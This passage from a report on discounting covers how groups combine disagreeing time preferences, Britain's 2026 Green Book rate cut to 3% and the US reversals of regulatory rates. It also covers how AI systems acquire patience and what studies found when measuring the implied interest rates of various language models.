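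A philosopher who thinks δ should be zero because everyone's welfare counts equally objects to averaging for a different reason. If she is right, the number of people who disagree with her doesn't affect the answer, just as a poll couldn't show that the death penalty was just. Averaging lets people settle on a rate while they still disagree, and someone can accept the result as fair without accepting it as correct.

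The schedule also works only if later decision-makers keep to it. If a new government in 2126 gives Stern's and Nordhaus's values equal weight again, the group's δ goes back to 0.8% and plans made in 2026 may no longer pass.

### Putting it to a vote

Majority voting seems to avoid the need to add up anyone's welfare. But if members vote on plans, the results may go round in a circle. Jackson and Yariv give an example with three voters, which looks like this if the plans provide between 4 and 16 units of consumption a year over three years:

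| Voter | Plan A: 10, 10, 10 | Plan B: 11, 4, 16 | Plan C: 12, 4, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about the first year | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Halves the weight with each year | 17.5 | 17 | 17.25 |
| Counts every year equally | 30 | 31 | 29 |

B beats A by two votes to one, C beats B and A beats C. If the group votes on two plans and then puts the winner against the third, whichever plan enters last wins. A delegate that chose the order of the votes could therefore choose the outcome while appearing to obey the majority.

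Voting once on the rate itself is safer. If each voter prefers rates closer to her own, the median rate beats any other rate in a majority vote between the two. With an odd number of voters, that rate belongs to one of them. A delegate that uses it for all later decisions will never reject a plan that everyone wants, and won't reverse itself. In Jackson and Yariv's terms the median voter is a dictator, but she has that position only because of how the others voted, and could lose it if their opinions changed. For the economists in the 2014 survey, the median would be 0.5%.

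The median is also harder to manipulate than the mean. A principal who wants a lower combined rate can always lower the mean by claiming to be more patient than she is, but if her rate is already below the median, exaggerating her patience doesn't change the median.

Millner and Heal (2014), in *Resolving Intertemporal Conflicts*, compare efficient planning with voting for a group that owns a common asset. A planner decides how much the group consumes each year and who gets it, to maximise the members' weighted welfare. Under voting, each member gets a fixed share of income and the group votes on total consumption. If the group can bind itself to its first plan, planning is better for everyone. If it can't, planners keep revising the plan, and each has to allow for what later ones will do, which is inefficient. Voting avoids this inefficiency, but it forces patient and impatient members to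 follow the same pattern of spending over time.

Millner and Heal then used the δ values from the economists' survey to see which loss was greater. Without a binding commitment, voting produced higher welfare for the group across a wide range of assumptions, and most members preferred it. So whether a delegate should plan for its principals or let them vote depends partly on whether anyone can hold it to a plan. A trust deed might hold a human trustee to one, but an AI agent whose users can change its instructions at any time is closer to the case without commitment.

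### Planners who might change their minds

So far everyone has been certain of their own δ. Millner (2020), in *Nondogmatic Social Discounting*, considers planners who have a view about δ but admit they may change their minds. He proves that all such planners agree on the discount rate for the very distant future, however much they disagree now.

Millner's *Non-paternalistic social discounting* works through a case with two camps. Its planners give weight to other views out of respect for the people who will hold them later, but the mathematics is similar. Each planner values this year's utility plus a discounted mixture of next year's welfare as the two camps will then judge it. Next year's judgements include a mixture of the following year's, and so on. The further ahead a planner looks, the more often the two camps' rates have been mixed, until both planners discount at the same rate.

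Suppose two planners have the same utility function but use the two families' rates, 1% and 5%. If each thinks she has a one-in-forty chance every year of adopting the other's view, both arrive at a long-run δ of about 2.3%. If the chance is one in a thousand, δ is about 1.1%. As the chance approaches zero, the shared rate approaches the more patient planner's 1%, which is also the long-run result of simple averaging. If the planners also disagree about μ and consumption keeps growing, the lower μ applies in the long run.

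*Nondogmatic Climate Policy* (2022) applies the idea to the social cost of carbon. Allowing for a change of view just once every 40 years makes the range of recommended costs five times narrower, and no one has to give up their present opinion.

The result doesn't apply to a planner who is sure that δ should be zero. She might accept that she could change her mind one day, but see that as a risk of becoming wrong rather than a reason to give the other view weight now. A delegate with several principals can ask them how settled their views are. If they admit to some doubt, it can treat their disagreement about the distant future as smaller than it looks, but it shouldn't assume that doubt for them. The result also helps little with decisions about the next few years, on which the planners still disagree.

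### Disagreement and uncertain growth

A single planner can also have good reason to use a falling discount rate if she is unsure how fast consumption will grow. Suppose her δ is zero and her μ is 2, and she thinks growth of 0.5% a year and 2.5% a year are equally likely. By the Ramsey rule, her discount rate should be 1% if growth is slow and 5% if it is fast. An extra pound in year t is therefore worth e^(−0.01t) or e^(−0.05t), and its expected value is the average of the two. The discount rate implied by this average starts at 3% and falls to 1.1% after a century, just as the two families' δ does.

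The rate falls for the same reason as in Barrage and Nordhaus's adjustment for uncertain growth: over a long period, the poorer future dominates the average. The economist Christian Gollier has developed this argument in detail. Lasting uncertainty is essential to it. If growth merely varies from year to year around a known average, Gollier's formula, which Drupp and colleagues set out, is

r = δ + μg − ½μ(μ + 1)σ²

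where σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth. With μ at 2 and σ at 2%, the last term lowers the rate by 0.12 percentage points at every horizon, so the rate is slightly lower but doesn't fall over time.

The planner and the two families have the same schedule, but only hers is a forecast. By 2056 she will have thirty more years of data. If growth has been fast, she should raise her rate towards 5%, and she may drop a plan she favoured in 2026. Changing her mind in response to new data isn't time inconsistency. But more data can't settle the families' disagreement about δ.

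For his best-known case for falling discount rates, published in 2001, Weitzman asked more than 2,000 economists for the right real interest rate for evaluating climate policy, and got answers from −3% to 27%. He treated the answers as uncertain estimates of one true rate and averaged the discount factors, which made the effective rate decline with time. Millner and Heal repeat Freeman and Groom's criticism that such answers mix tastes with beliefs. An economist who said 2% and another who said 4% might have had different forecasts of growth or different views about later generations, and evidence could eventually settle only the first disagreement. Weitzman didn't ask for their reasons. Drupp and colleagues surveyed economists about growth and δ separately, and found wide disagreement on both.

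Freeman and Groom recommend that Britain use a rate of 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% from then until year 75 and 2.25% until year 125. They based the decline on models of uncertain British growth, but also consulted survey answers and other governments' practice, so the schedule is only partly a forecast.

A trustee or AI agent that uses a falling discount rate for several principals needs to record why the rate falls. If the cause is uncertainty about growth, the delegate should revise the rate as new growth figures arrive, and can cite them to explain any change of plan. If the cause is disagreement among the principals, new growth figures are no reason to change the group's δ, and a delegate that drops the agreed plan anyway sides with one principal against another.

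## How Britain and the United States set and reset their official rates

Officials who appraise public projects need a discount rate whether or not economists agree on one. Britain used 3.5% from 2003 until October 2026 and now uses 3%. The United States replaced its two rates for regulations, 3% and 7%, with a single rate of 2% in 2023, then restored the earlier rates in 2025. Each change could have come from new evidence, a new method or a new government.

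### Britain before the 2026 review

Freeman and Groom trace British practice to the early 1970s, when the Treasury wanted nationalised industries to earn returns closer to those of private firms. The Treasury used the social opportunity cost approach for public spending until 2003, by which time the rate was 6%.

The Treasury then changed its method, basing the rate on social time preference, and cut it to 3.5%. This raised the present value of a £1,000 benefit due in 30 years from £174 to £356. The new Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, also introduced lower rates for benefits more than 30 years away, and many other governments copied the idea.

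The 3.5% rate survived two further reviews. Groom, Freeman and Michael Spackman examined its components in a 2018 report for the Treasury. A 2021 review of the environment concluded that if nature becomes scarcer, officials should put a higher price on it and leave the discount rate unchanged. Freeman and Groom (2016) had judged the Green Book's δ, μ and g consistent with recent academic estimates in *Discounting for Environmental Accounts*, but ten years later they recommended changing two of the three.

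### The review and the decision

The 2026 review began with complaints that the rate was too high. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had reopened the Green Book in January 2025. The University of Exeter's *Exeter economist to co-lead Treasury review of Green Book discount rate* cites her concern that the guidance assessed projects meant to transform a region or the economy poorly. Some people the Treasury then consulted argued that the discount rate was unfair to such projects because their benefits come late.

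On 16 December 2025, HM Treasury published *Review of discounting in the Green Book* (2025), the terms of reference for Freeman and Groom's review. The Treasury asked them whether to keep social time preference, whether the values of δ, μ and g still held, and whether transformational projects should have a different rate. Freeman and Groom had full authority over what they published. Treasury officials met them monthly to check progress but agreed not to influence the findings. The Treasury kept the right to reject any recommendation.

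Over the next six months, the two economists surveyed stakeholders, held panels with academics from several countries, recalibrated their models and showed preliminary conclusions to the Treasury and other public bodies. Outside groups also sent advice, including CETEx, whose *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book* recommended keeping social time preference, as did most survey respondents. Freeman and Groom published their report on 30 June 2026.

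Freeman and Groom do not seem to have tailored their advice to please critics of the high rate, although ministers had ordered the review in response to those critics and may have wanted a lower rate. They raised μ, which on its own pushes the rate up. They also found no convincing case for a lower risk-free rate for transformational projects, and opposed separate rates for poorer regions.

Keir Starmer's government commissioned the review and its successor acted on it. On 4 September, before publishing its response to the report, the Treasury announced that the rate would fall to 3%. The Treasury aimed to give transport, housing and social infrastructure a "fairer hearing", according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026). The new chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the cut in the Budget on 28 October, and the Treasury released its 19-page response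 the same day. According to the University of York, ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full, five in part and three not at all. They also agreed to review the rate every five years.

### Where the 3% came from

To build their rate, Freeman and Groom estimated a rate for risk-free benefits, then added a premium because most public projects carry some risk.

| Component | Old value | Plausible range | Recommended value | Main basis for the new value |
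|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, δ | 0.5% | 0 or 0.5% | 0.5% | Expert opinion and judgement |
| Elasticity of marginal utility, μ | 1 | 1 to 1.5 | 1.25 | Data for the range, judgement within it |
| Growth, g | 2% | 1% to 1.75% | 1.5% | Data and official forecasts |
| Rare disasters | None | −1% to 0 | −0.5% | Economic models, judgement about the size |
| **δ + μg + rare disasters** | **2.5%** | | **1.875%** | Arithmetic |
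| Risk-free rate | 2.5% | | 2% | Judgement, after comparison with other evidence |
| Risk premium, L | 1% | | 1% | Judgement between two methods |
| **Headline rate** | **3.5%** | | **3%** | |

The range for δ, the rate of pure time preference, contains only two values. This is unusual for an estimate, but it makes sense if the choice is between two ethical positions. One sets δ at zero and deals with fairness to the present separately, while the other allows some pure time preference. Freeman and Groom kept the existing 0.5%, citing the best available evidence and expert opinion. They also considered good empirical estimates scarce, so the choice rested mostly on judgement.

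**Elasticity of marginal utility.** The old μ of 1 was at the bottom of the likely range in British evidence, and survey respondents and experts thought it too low. The Green Book already used a similar number, 1.3, to give more weight to benefits for people on low incomes. Freeman and Groom recommended 1.25 partly so that the same number could be used for both this weighting and discounting. At 1.25, an extra pound counts about 2.4 times as much for someone with half another person's income.

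Using one number for both purposes prevents the inconsistency that Weitzman found in Stern, who worried about today's poor but used a low μ. It also means that if a minister raised the number to 1.5 to help poorer regions, the discount rate would rise by nearly 0.4 points, and projects that benefit richer future generations would look worse.

The old growth figure of 2% was the average growth of consumption per person between 1949 and 1999. The new figure of 1.5% broadly matches the Bank of England's consumption data for the past 50 years and the long-term assumptions of the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster. This is the best-supported change in the table, although a forecast for the next 30 years can still be wrong.

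**Rare disasters.** This new term allows for the extra value of a guaranteed pound after a very deep slump. With a μ of 1.25, a 1 in 275 chance each year of a lasting slump that halves consumption would lower the risk-free rate by about half a percentage point. Britain has had few such slumps, so its own data can't establish the probability, and Freeman and Groom chose the middle of a range one percentage point wide.

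The four components add up to 1.875%. Freeman and Groom rightly didn't want this figure taken literally, since the total could be anywhere from 0% to about 3.1%, depending on the value chosen from each component's range.

They therefore compared it with other evidence. Real yields on British government bonds were slightly over 2%, and their survey and much foreign guidance also pointed to about 2%, so they rounded up.

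The old formula included a 1% allowance for catastrophe, L, which combined the risk of extinction, people's ordinary risk of dying and the chance that a project would become obsolete, without specifying how much each contributed. The new formula keeps the 1% as a risk premium, to compensate for the fact that most public projects tend to pay off best when the economy is doing well. Freeman and Groom had already defended the same number on these grounds in 2016.

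Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued that a government can ignore a project's risk because it spreads the risk over so many taxpayers. Freeman and Groom think recent evidence makes this hard to defend. Spreading a loss doesn't help much if the project fails in the same years that the rest of the economy does badly.

The size of the premium is less certain than its existence. Models based on social welfare supported a premium of about 0.5%, while market evidence suggested 1.9%. The market estimate starts from the premium of about 5% on British shares and is reduced because returns on public projects vary less with the economy and governments face fewer taxes and other frictions than private investors. Survey answers were closer to 1%.

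Social time preference and social opportunity cost give nearly the same rate for risk-free benefits, 1.875% and just over 2% respectively. With their risk premiums included, the rates are about 2.4% and 4%, so the choice between the two approaches still matters. The official 3% rate is a compromise between them, although the Treasury describes its approach as social time preference.

Four adjustments produced the half-point cut. Lower growth takes 0.5 points off the old rate, the higher μ adds 0.375, the rare disaster term takes off another 0.5, and rounding adds 0.125. If Freeman and Groom had only replaced the outdated growth figure, the rate would also have come to 3%, so new evidence was enough to justify the cut, whatever ministers hoped for. But someone who accepts the higher μ and rejects the disaster term should want a rate of about 3.4%.

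Because δ stayed at 0.5%, none of the cut reflects greater concern for later generations. Later benefits count for more mainly because the review projects that people will be less rich than the old formula assumed, and because it allows for the chance that they will be much poorer.

For a benefit of £1,000 due in 30 years, the change raises the present value from £356 to £412. On the report's full declining schedule, the same benefit due in a century would be worth £78, up from £51.

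### One rate for every department

Freeman and Groom wanted the Green Book to give a single rate for any given delay and level of risk. They recommended abolishing the separate health rate of 1.5%. Officials would instead put a money value on health in each future year, let that value rise as people get richer, and discount it like any other benefit.

If the value of health rises by 2% a year, applying the ordinary rate of 3.5% is almost the same as discounting health at 1.5%. Lowering the ordinary rate to 3% lowers the effective rate to about 1%. So the reform would favour prevention programmes slightly more than the old health rate did, unless officials also lowered their estimate of how fast the value of health rises. Freeman and Groom recommended more research on that estimate and considered about 2% an acceptable default until then.

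The report allowed one main exception, for projects that work like insurance for society. Pandemic preparations, for example, do little good in most years but a great deal in a disaster, when people most need help. For such projects the report proposed a risk premium of −0.5%, giving a rate of 1.5% for the first 30 years. At that rate, a £1,000 benefit due in 30 years would be worth £640 today. Departments would have to persuade the Treasury that their project qualified, because almost any department could describe its work as a kind of insurance.

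### The dispute over a second test at zero

Before the review, the Green Book's guidance was to appraise very long-term projects twice, once with δ at 0.5% and once with δ at zero. Freeman and Groom recommended dropping the second test. They argued that a present value should express the Treasury's single best estimate of how much a project adds to social welfare. For projects that affect several generations, they proposed that officials also publish the undiscounted benefits and costs for each period, so that ministers could discuss fairness separately.

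Suppose a coastal scheme costs £100 million now and brings benefits of £1 billion in a century. On the recommended schedule, the benefits are worth £78 million today, so the scheme fails. If δ is zero and everything else stays the same, they are worth £127 million and it passes. Under the old rules a minister would see both results, but under the new advice she would see only the first, along with a profile showing the £100 million cost in 2026 and the £1 billion benefit in 2126.

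The profile has an advantage over the second test. Two schemes can have the same present value even though one pays steady benefits and the other leaves a large clean-up bill for people in 2120. A second total, calculated with a different δ, could still hide that bill in a single figure. *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), from the actuaries' professional body, the IFoA, makes the related argument that decision makers should see which generations bear the costs.

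A single rate also makes it harder for a department to choose whichever result favours its project. With two official rates, supporters of the coastal scheme would quote £127 million and its opponents £78 million, both within the rules.

But the undiscounted profile doesn't answer the same question as the second test. A planner who sets δ at zero still discounts for growth and risk, so she values the scheme's benefits at £127 million. The undiscounted figure of £1 billion would greatly exaggerate her case for building it. The profile also has no threshold for approving a scheme, so a minister has to decide for herself how much weight to give the later figures, which discounting was supposed to help with.

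Freeman and Groom's approach also risks counting fairness to the present twice. Kelleher proposed a separate judgement about fairness alongside a δ of zero, so that concern for people alive now entered only once. Freeman and Groom add the separate discussion but keep δ at 0.5%. If δ is positive partly because a zero rate would place too heavy a burden on people alive now, a minister who then marks the scheme down for burdening today's taxpayers has counted that burden again.

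The old test applied only to very long-term projects, for which δ matters most. The review's range includes zero as a plausible value, so a minister deciding on the coastal scheme has good reason to know that it would pass if δ were zero. The Treasury could show her this and still use a single headline rate to rank projects.

In its guidelines for economic analysis, the US EPA (2024) had already told analysts to present the full stream of benefits and costs both undiscounted and discounted, which is part of what Freeman and Groom wanted.

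### From 3% and 7% to 2% and back

In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations in a document called Circular A-4. In the 2003 version, OMB asked agencies to report results at two discount rates. The 3% rate came from the real yield on ten-year government bonds over the previous thirty years and represented the rate at which people trade present for future consumption. The 7% rate was an estimate of the average pre-tax return on private capital and represented the return that would be lost if a regulation displaced investment.

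In 2023 Joe Biden's administration replaced both rates with 2%. OMB's *Circular A-94 Appendix D* (2023), a companion document on public investment, sets out the calculation. Officials averaged real ten-year yields over the thirty years to 2022, which gave 1.7%, and then added 0.3 points to reflect a different measure of inflation, based on all consumer spending.

The rate fell from 3% to 2% mostly because bond yields had come down; the method was nearly the same as in 2003. Dropping the 7% rate, however, changed the method. Analysts could instead account for displaced investment through the consumption-equivalent approach, which Kelleher prefers and EPA calls the shadow price of capital approach.

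OMB (2023) called its new 2% rate a social rate of time preference, the term Britain uses, but derived it from market yields without choosing a δ or a μ. For public investments where analysts had not otherwise accounted for risk, it added a premium to this risk-free rate, bringing the total to 3.1%. Three years later, British officials reached almost the same rate by a different method.

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and reversed the change within two weeks. In an executive order on deregulation, he told OMB's director to revoke the 2023 circular and restore the 2003 one, with its rates of 3% and 7%. In another order, signed on his first day, he withdrew the carbon estimates that a group of federal agencies had produced.

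EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* objects that the 2023 revision had gone through expert peer review and public comment, while President Trump tried to undo it "with a stroke of the pen". EDGI, a network that monitors federal environmental data, favours the lower rate. Biden's officials also had a political interest in a lower rate because it helps justify climate regulation. But they published a calculation that anyone could check, while Trump's order was not based on a new calculation.

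Bond yields do not support the return to 3%. For 2026, OMB (2026) put real interest rates at 1.6% on ten-year government bonds and 2.0% on thirty-year bonds. Applying the 2003 method to recent decades gives about 2%, so the restored 3% is out of date. The case for 7% is stronger, because regulations displace some private investment and economists have long disagreed about how to account for it. But that is an argument about method, and it would justify showing 7% next to an updated consumption rate.

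Federal agencies currently use different rates for different decisions, in contrast to the single rate that Freeman and Groom recommended for Britain.

| Decision in 2026 | Real or prescribed rate | $1,000 due in 30 years is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the cost of ways to do the same job over 30 years | 2% | $552 |
| Regulation, lower rate | 3% | $412 |
| Planning water projects | 3.25% | $383 |
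| Regulation, higher rate | 7% | $131 |

The 2% in the first row applies to choices such as leasing or buying a building. OMB's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026) bars agencies from using these rates for regulations or for cost-benefit analysis of public investment. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Change in Discount Rate for Water Resources Planning* (2026) gives the 3.25% for water projects. Some variation is defensible, since rent under a signed lease is much more certain than the benefits of cleaner air. But the lower regulatory rate is also supposed to reflect safe government bonds, so risk doesn't explain why it is a full point above the 2%.

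Withdrawing the carbon estimates can affect a climate rule more than the choice among these rates. If an agency puts no value on the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, its calculated benefit from preventing that damage is zero whether the rate is 2%, 3% or 7%.

The 2023 circular scheduled an update to its default rate every three years, starting in 2026, to keep up with the evidence. Its revocation cancelled both the rate and the timetable. Britain's next review is due by 2031, and Freeman and Groom advise an earlier one if growth forecasts change substantially or real bond yields stay below zero for a long time. The British schedule is only a commitment by ministers, so a later government could drop it too.

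## How patience gets into AI systems and how patient current models are

Britain and the United States publish their official discount rates, so anyone can look up how much weight an official should give to a benefit thirty years away. An AI agent that decides whether to spend or save a user's money also weighs the present against the future, but possibly at a rate that nobody chose or wrote down. Its patience can come from its developers' training methods, the human behaviour it learned from, or written instructions. Researchers have begun to measure this patience by offering models sums of money at different dates.

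### The discount factor in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns which actions bring the highest total. The designer sets a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its full value.

A step can last a second or a year, so γ has no meaning in calendar time until one knows the length of a step. With n steps in a year, the equivalent yearly discount rate is

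r = γ⁻ⁿ − 1

and the discount factor that matches a given yearly rate is

γ = (1 + r)^(−1/n)

A common choice for the discount factor, γ, is 0.99. If each step is a day, a reward a year away keeps only 2.6% of its weight. To match the 3.5% annual rate that Britain used until October 2026, γ would have to be about 0.99991.

| Length of a step | Weight left after a year if γ = 0.99 | Equivalent yearly rate | γ that matches 3.5% a year |
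|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 2.6% | 3,800% | 0.99991 |
| Week | 59% | 69% | 0.99934 |
| Month | 89% | 13% | 0.99714 |
| Year | 99% | 1% | 0.96618 |

Suppose an agent looks after a building and makes one decision a day. A £50 boiler service now would prevent a £1,000 repair in a year. With γ at 0.99, avoiding the repair is worth about £26 today, so the agent skips the service. With γ at 0.99991, it is worth about £970.

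A designer may set the discount factor γ to 0.99 just to keep the total reward finite, without having a view about how much the future matters. Any γ below 1 does this even if a task never ends, as Skalse and Abate (2025) note in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99 and infinite when γ is 1. Economists had the same problem when they tried to rank endless futures without discounting.

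Designers also often choose a lower γ so that the system learns reliably, even though this shortens its horizon. When γ is very close to 1, the estimated value of an action depends on thousands of later steps, and errors in predicting them can make training unstable.

The γ used in training doesn't necessarily become the trained system's patience. For the building agent it probably does, because the rewards in training arrive on the dates the agent has to plan for. But a language model that learns to give pension advice may write its answer in a few seconds and be scored straight away. γ applies to the steps between writing the answer and getting the score, not to the forty years before the user retires. The model learns to recommend whatever the people scoring its answers favour, which could be saving even with a low γ, or spending even with γ at 1.

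### Learning patience from people

Developers can also have a system infer people's values from their behavior. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes someone's choices and looks for a reward function (a score for each outcome) that would explain them. To do this, it must assume something about how that person discounts future rewards.

Most methods assume exponential discounting, in which the discount rate is constant. Psychologists find that a hyperbolic curve usually fits people's choices better. This curve gives a benefit at delay t a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where a higher k means less patience. The yearly discount rate is high for short delays and falls for longer ones, which produces time inconsistency.

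Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a gym membership. Joining costs 1 unit of reward, exercising one step later costs 16, and the benefits one step after that are worth 30. If k is 1, the plan's value at the start is −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so a person would join. Once she is at the gym, exercising costs the full 16 and the benefits are worth only 30/2 = 15, so she would rather go home.

She might stick to her first plan, join and exercise. She might fail to foresee her change of mind, join and then go home. Or she might foresee it and never join. An agent that sees her turn down the membership can't tell from this alone whether she dislikes exercise or knows that she wouldn't go.

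Skalse and Abate prove more generally that a person's behaviour usually doesn't reveal enough about her values for an agent to plan for her with a different discount function, even if the agent has unlimited observations and knows exactly how she discounts.

For example, suppose a woman gives benefits a year away half their weight, and her choices show that spending some money now is worth one unit more to her than saving it. Spending might be worth 2 units now and saving 2 units next year, which she counts as 1. Or spending might be worth 10 units and saving 18, which she counts as 9. She would behave identically in both cases. An agent that gave next year's benefits 90% of their full weight should spend in the first case, where 2 is more than 1.8, but save in the second, where 16.2 is more than 10.

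The proof assumes that the agent is uncertain about her values but knows her discount function. A real agent would usually have to learn both, which adds the problem economists face when they infer δ from a market return. It could avoid the ambiguity by copying her discounting exactly, but if she discounts hyperbolically, it would copy her reversals too. It would often be simpler to ask her how much she would enjoy the savings if they arrived today, so that the agent could distinguish how much she values them from how much she discounts the delay.

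An inaccurate model of a person is sometimes more useful than an accurate one. In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) consider a health app that decides when to encourage someone to do her physical therapy. They report that researchers usually model people as exponential discounters because this makes planning much easier to compute. They then derive a constant discount factor γ for the app to use with someone who discounts hyperbolically. Under their assumptions, the app never misses a necessary reminder, though it sends some unnecessary ones.

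In their simulations, a constant γ outperformed hyperbolic models of the person when the app also had to learn how its environment worked, even though the simulated people discounted hyperbolically. The method deliberately errs towards treating her as short-sighted. This is a sensible compromise for reminders, because an extra message is a nuisance while a missed one could set back her recovery. But an agent that used the same γ to manage her savings would probably spend too much of them.

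Language models learn from people less directly, through the text people write and the ratings they give to answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that models' preferences become more alike as the models get larger, and suggested that training text is a cause. If text also shapes patience, a model's patience may reflect what people write about the future rather than how they act.

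Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues give a small example of this in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026). They told Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, to play a heroin user answering a questionnaire about sooner and later sums of money. In the original human study, heroin patients had discounted about twice as steeply as other people. But when Qwen3-8B reasoned in writing before answering, it chose the later sum on 22 of 27 questions and wrote about recovery and self-control.

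### What developers write down

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic intends for its model Claude. Anthropic uses the document in training and reports that it directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but accepts that Claude's answers may not always match it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) does a similar job for OpenAI's models. It combines fixed rules with defaults that users and developers can override, on the grounds that no default will suit everyone. Patience fits naturally among the defaults. If a user says that her rent is due on Friday, a model has good reason to take a smaller sum now, even if by default it would wait for a larger one.

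In a February 2025 announcement, OpenAI said its models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. Pressing every user to save, or every user to buy, would be hard to reconcile with this. The principle is a reason to ask a user about her plans rather than assume a discount rate for her.

General guidance of this kind can rule out bad advice without settling how patient a model should be. A model told to protect its users' long-term interests shouldn't encourage someone to gamble away her savings, but it could follow that instruction and still discount at either 4% or 11% a year. Offered $100 now or $108 next year, it would wait at the first rate and take the $100 at the second. The developer could settle the choice by specifying a rate, although any single rate would suit some users badly.

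OpenAI ranks its own instructions above those of the developers who build on its models, and developers' instructions above users'. A shop that builds an assistant earns more if customers buy today, so it has a motive to make the assistant less patient than customers would like, and a customer who saw only the recommendation might not notice. OpenAI has argued that people need clearer expectations about the trade-offs its models make, and an interest rate would be an unusually clear way to describe the trade-off between present and future benefits.

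### A hundred dollars now or more later

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *EconEvals*. They told 16 models to choose "for a user" between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. The larger sum ranged from $100.10 to $105 for the one-month delay and from $111 to $250 for the five-year delay. Each model answered every question 20 times, with the order of the options reversed half the time.

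Fish and colleagues then found each model's implied interest rate, the yearly rate that best fit its choices. The rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table converts some of these rates into the smallest later sum that each model should accept in place of $100 today.

| Model | Implied interest rate | Sum needed in one year | Sum needed in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
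| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | $104 | $121 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | $105 | $128 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | $105 | $130 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | $106 | $131 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | $112 | $176 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | $112 | $177 |

These sums assume continuous compounding. With yearly compounding, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would need about $111 and $172.

A gap that looks minor over one year therefore becomes large over five. If a user were offered a choice between $100 now and $150 in five years, an agent that followed GPT-5 mini's rate would wait for the $150, and one that followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's would take the $100. The user might not know that her choice of software had determined the outcome.

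The models' choices were fairly consistent. On a scale where 1 means that a single interest rate explains every choice, all but one model scored at least 0.80, and GPT-5 scored 0.98. When Fish and colleagues added a user's name to the prompt, testing 36 names on six models, the choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation in implied rates and the names had no significant effect overall. The rates were therefore stable under one minor change to the prompt, but this test doesn't show how they would respond to information that ought to matter, such as the user's age or debts.

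Fish and colleagues also tested 15 of the models with an interest rate written into the prompt. Each chose correctly at least 94% of the time, even though the questions included the sums closest to the break-even point. These models could accurately apply a rate that a user gave them. Few users are likely to give one, and Fish and colleagues warn that a model may follow its own tendencies when its instructions are incomplete.

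Newer models were not always more patient. The implied rate fell from 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.3% for Claude 4.5 Opus, but rose from 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11.3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. On the five-year questions alone, the two Gemini models had rates of 5.5% and 9.0%. At those rates, $100 now is equivalent to about $132 and $157 in five years, so upgrading could change the model's choice from waiting for $140 to taking $100 now.

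Gemini 3 Pro Preview's explanations suggest that impatience was only part of the reason. In one of 20 trials, it chose $100 now over $105 in a month. It wrote that the user might need cash for an emergency, that the payer might default, and that $5 was hardly worth waiting for. A person could give all three reasons without caring less about her welfare next month, so the implied rate combines these reasons with any pure time preference.

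### Whether the rate falls with delay

Mazeika and colleagues instead studied the shape of models' discounting. They offered models a choice between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after one to sixty months. For each delay, they estimated the sum at which a model was equally likely to choose either option, then compared how well exponential and hyperbolic curves fitted the results. The hyperbolic curve fitted OpenAI's GPT-4o closely, while the exponential curve fitted poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with model size, though the main analysis left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

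They conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The shape of a discount curve alone doesn't show this. A hyperbolic discounter with a k of 0.1 per year gives a benefit a century away about 9% of its full weight, which is far more than under a constant 10% rate but much less than the 37% under a constant 1% rate.

Fish and colleagues' results only partly support the hyperbolic account. A hyperbolic chooser's implied rate should keep falling as the delay gets longer. With a k of 0.1, for example, it would be 10% over one year and 8.4% over five.

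| Model | One month | Six months | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

Only one of the 16 models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had a discount rate that fell at every step. The rate rose between one year and five years for 12 of them. GPT-4o, which both teams tested, discounted much more steeply over a month than over longer delays, but its rate then levelled off.

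A fixed premium for any delay, whatever its length, could explain a high one-month rate just as well. At 12.7% a year, GPT-4o required about $1.06 extra to wait a month for $100, compared with 50 cents at 6%. A fixed premium of 56 cents would account for the difference, roughly doubling the one-month rate while hardly affecting the five-year rate. Fish and colleagues suggest switching costs of this sort, and mention hyperbolic discounting as the alternative.

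The two explanations have different consequences for a delegate. A delegate that applies a small fixed charge will sometimes turn down a good short-term offer. A hyperbolic delegate may also make a plan for 2030 and abandon it when 2030 comes. Fish and colleagues' data are better suited to detecting a change of a few percentage points, because they used smaller steps between the sums than a range of half to thirty times would allow. On that evidence, hyperbolic discounting is not a general feature of recent models.

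### Telling a model to be patient

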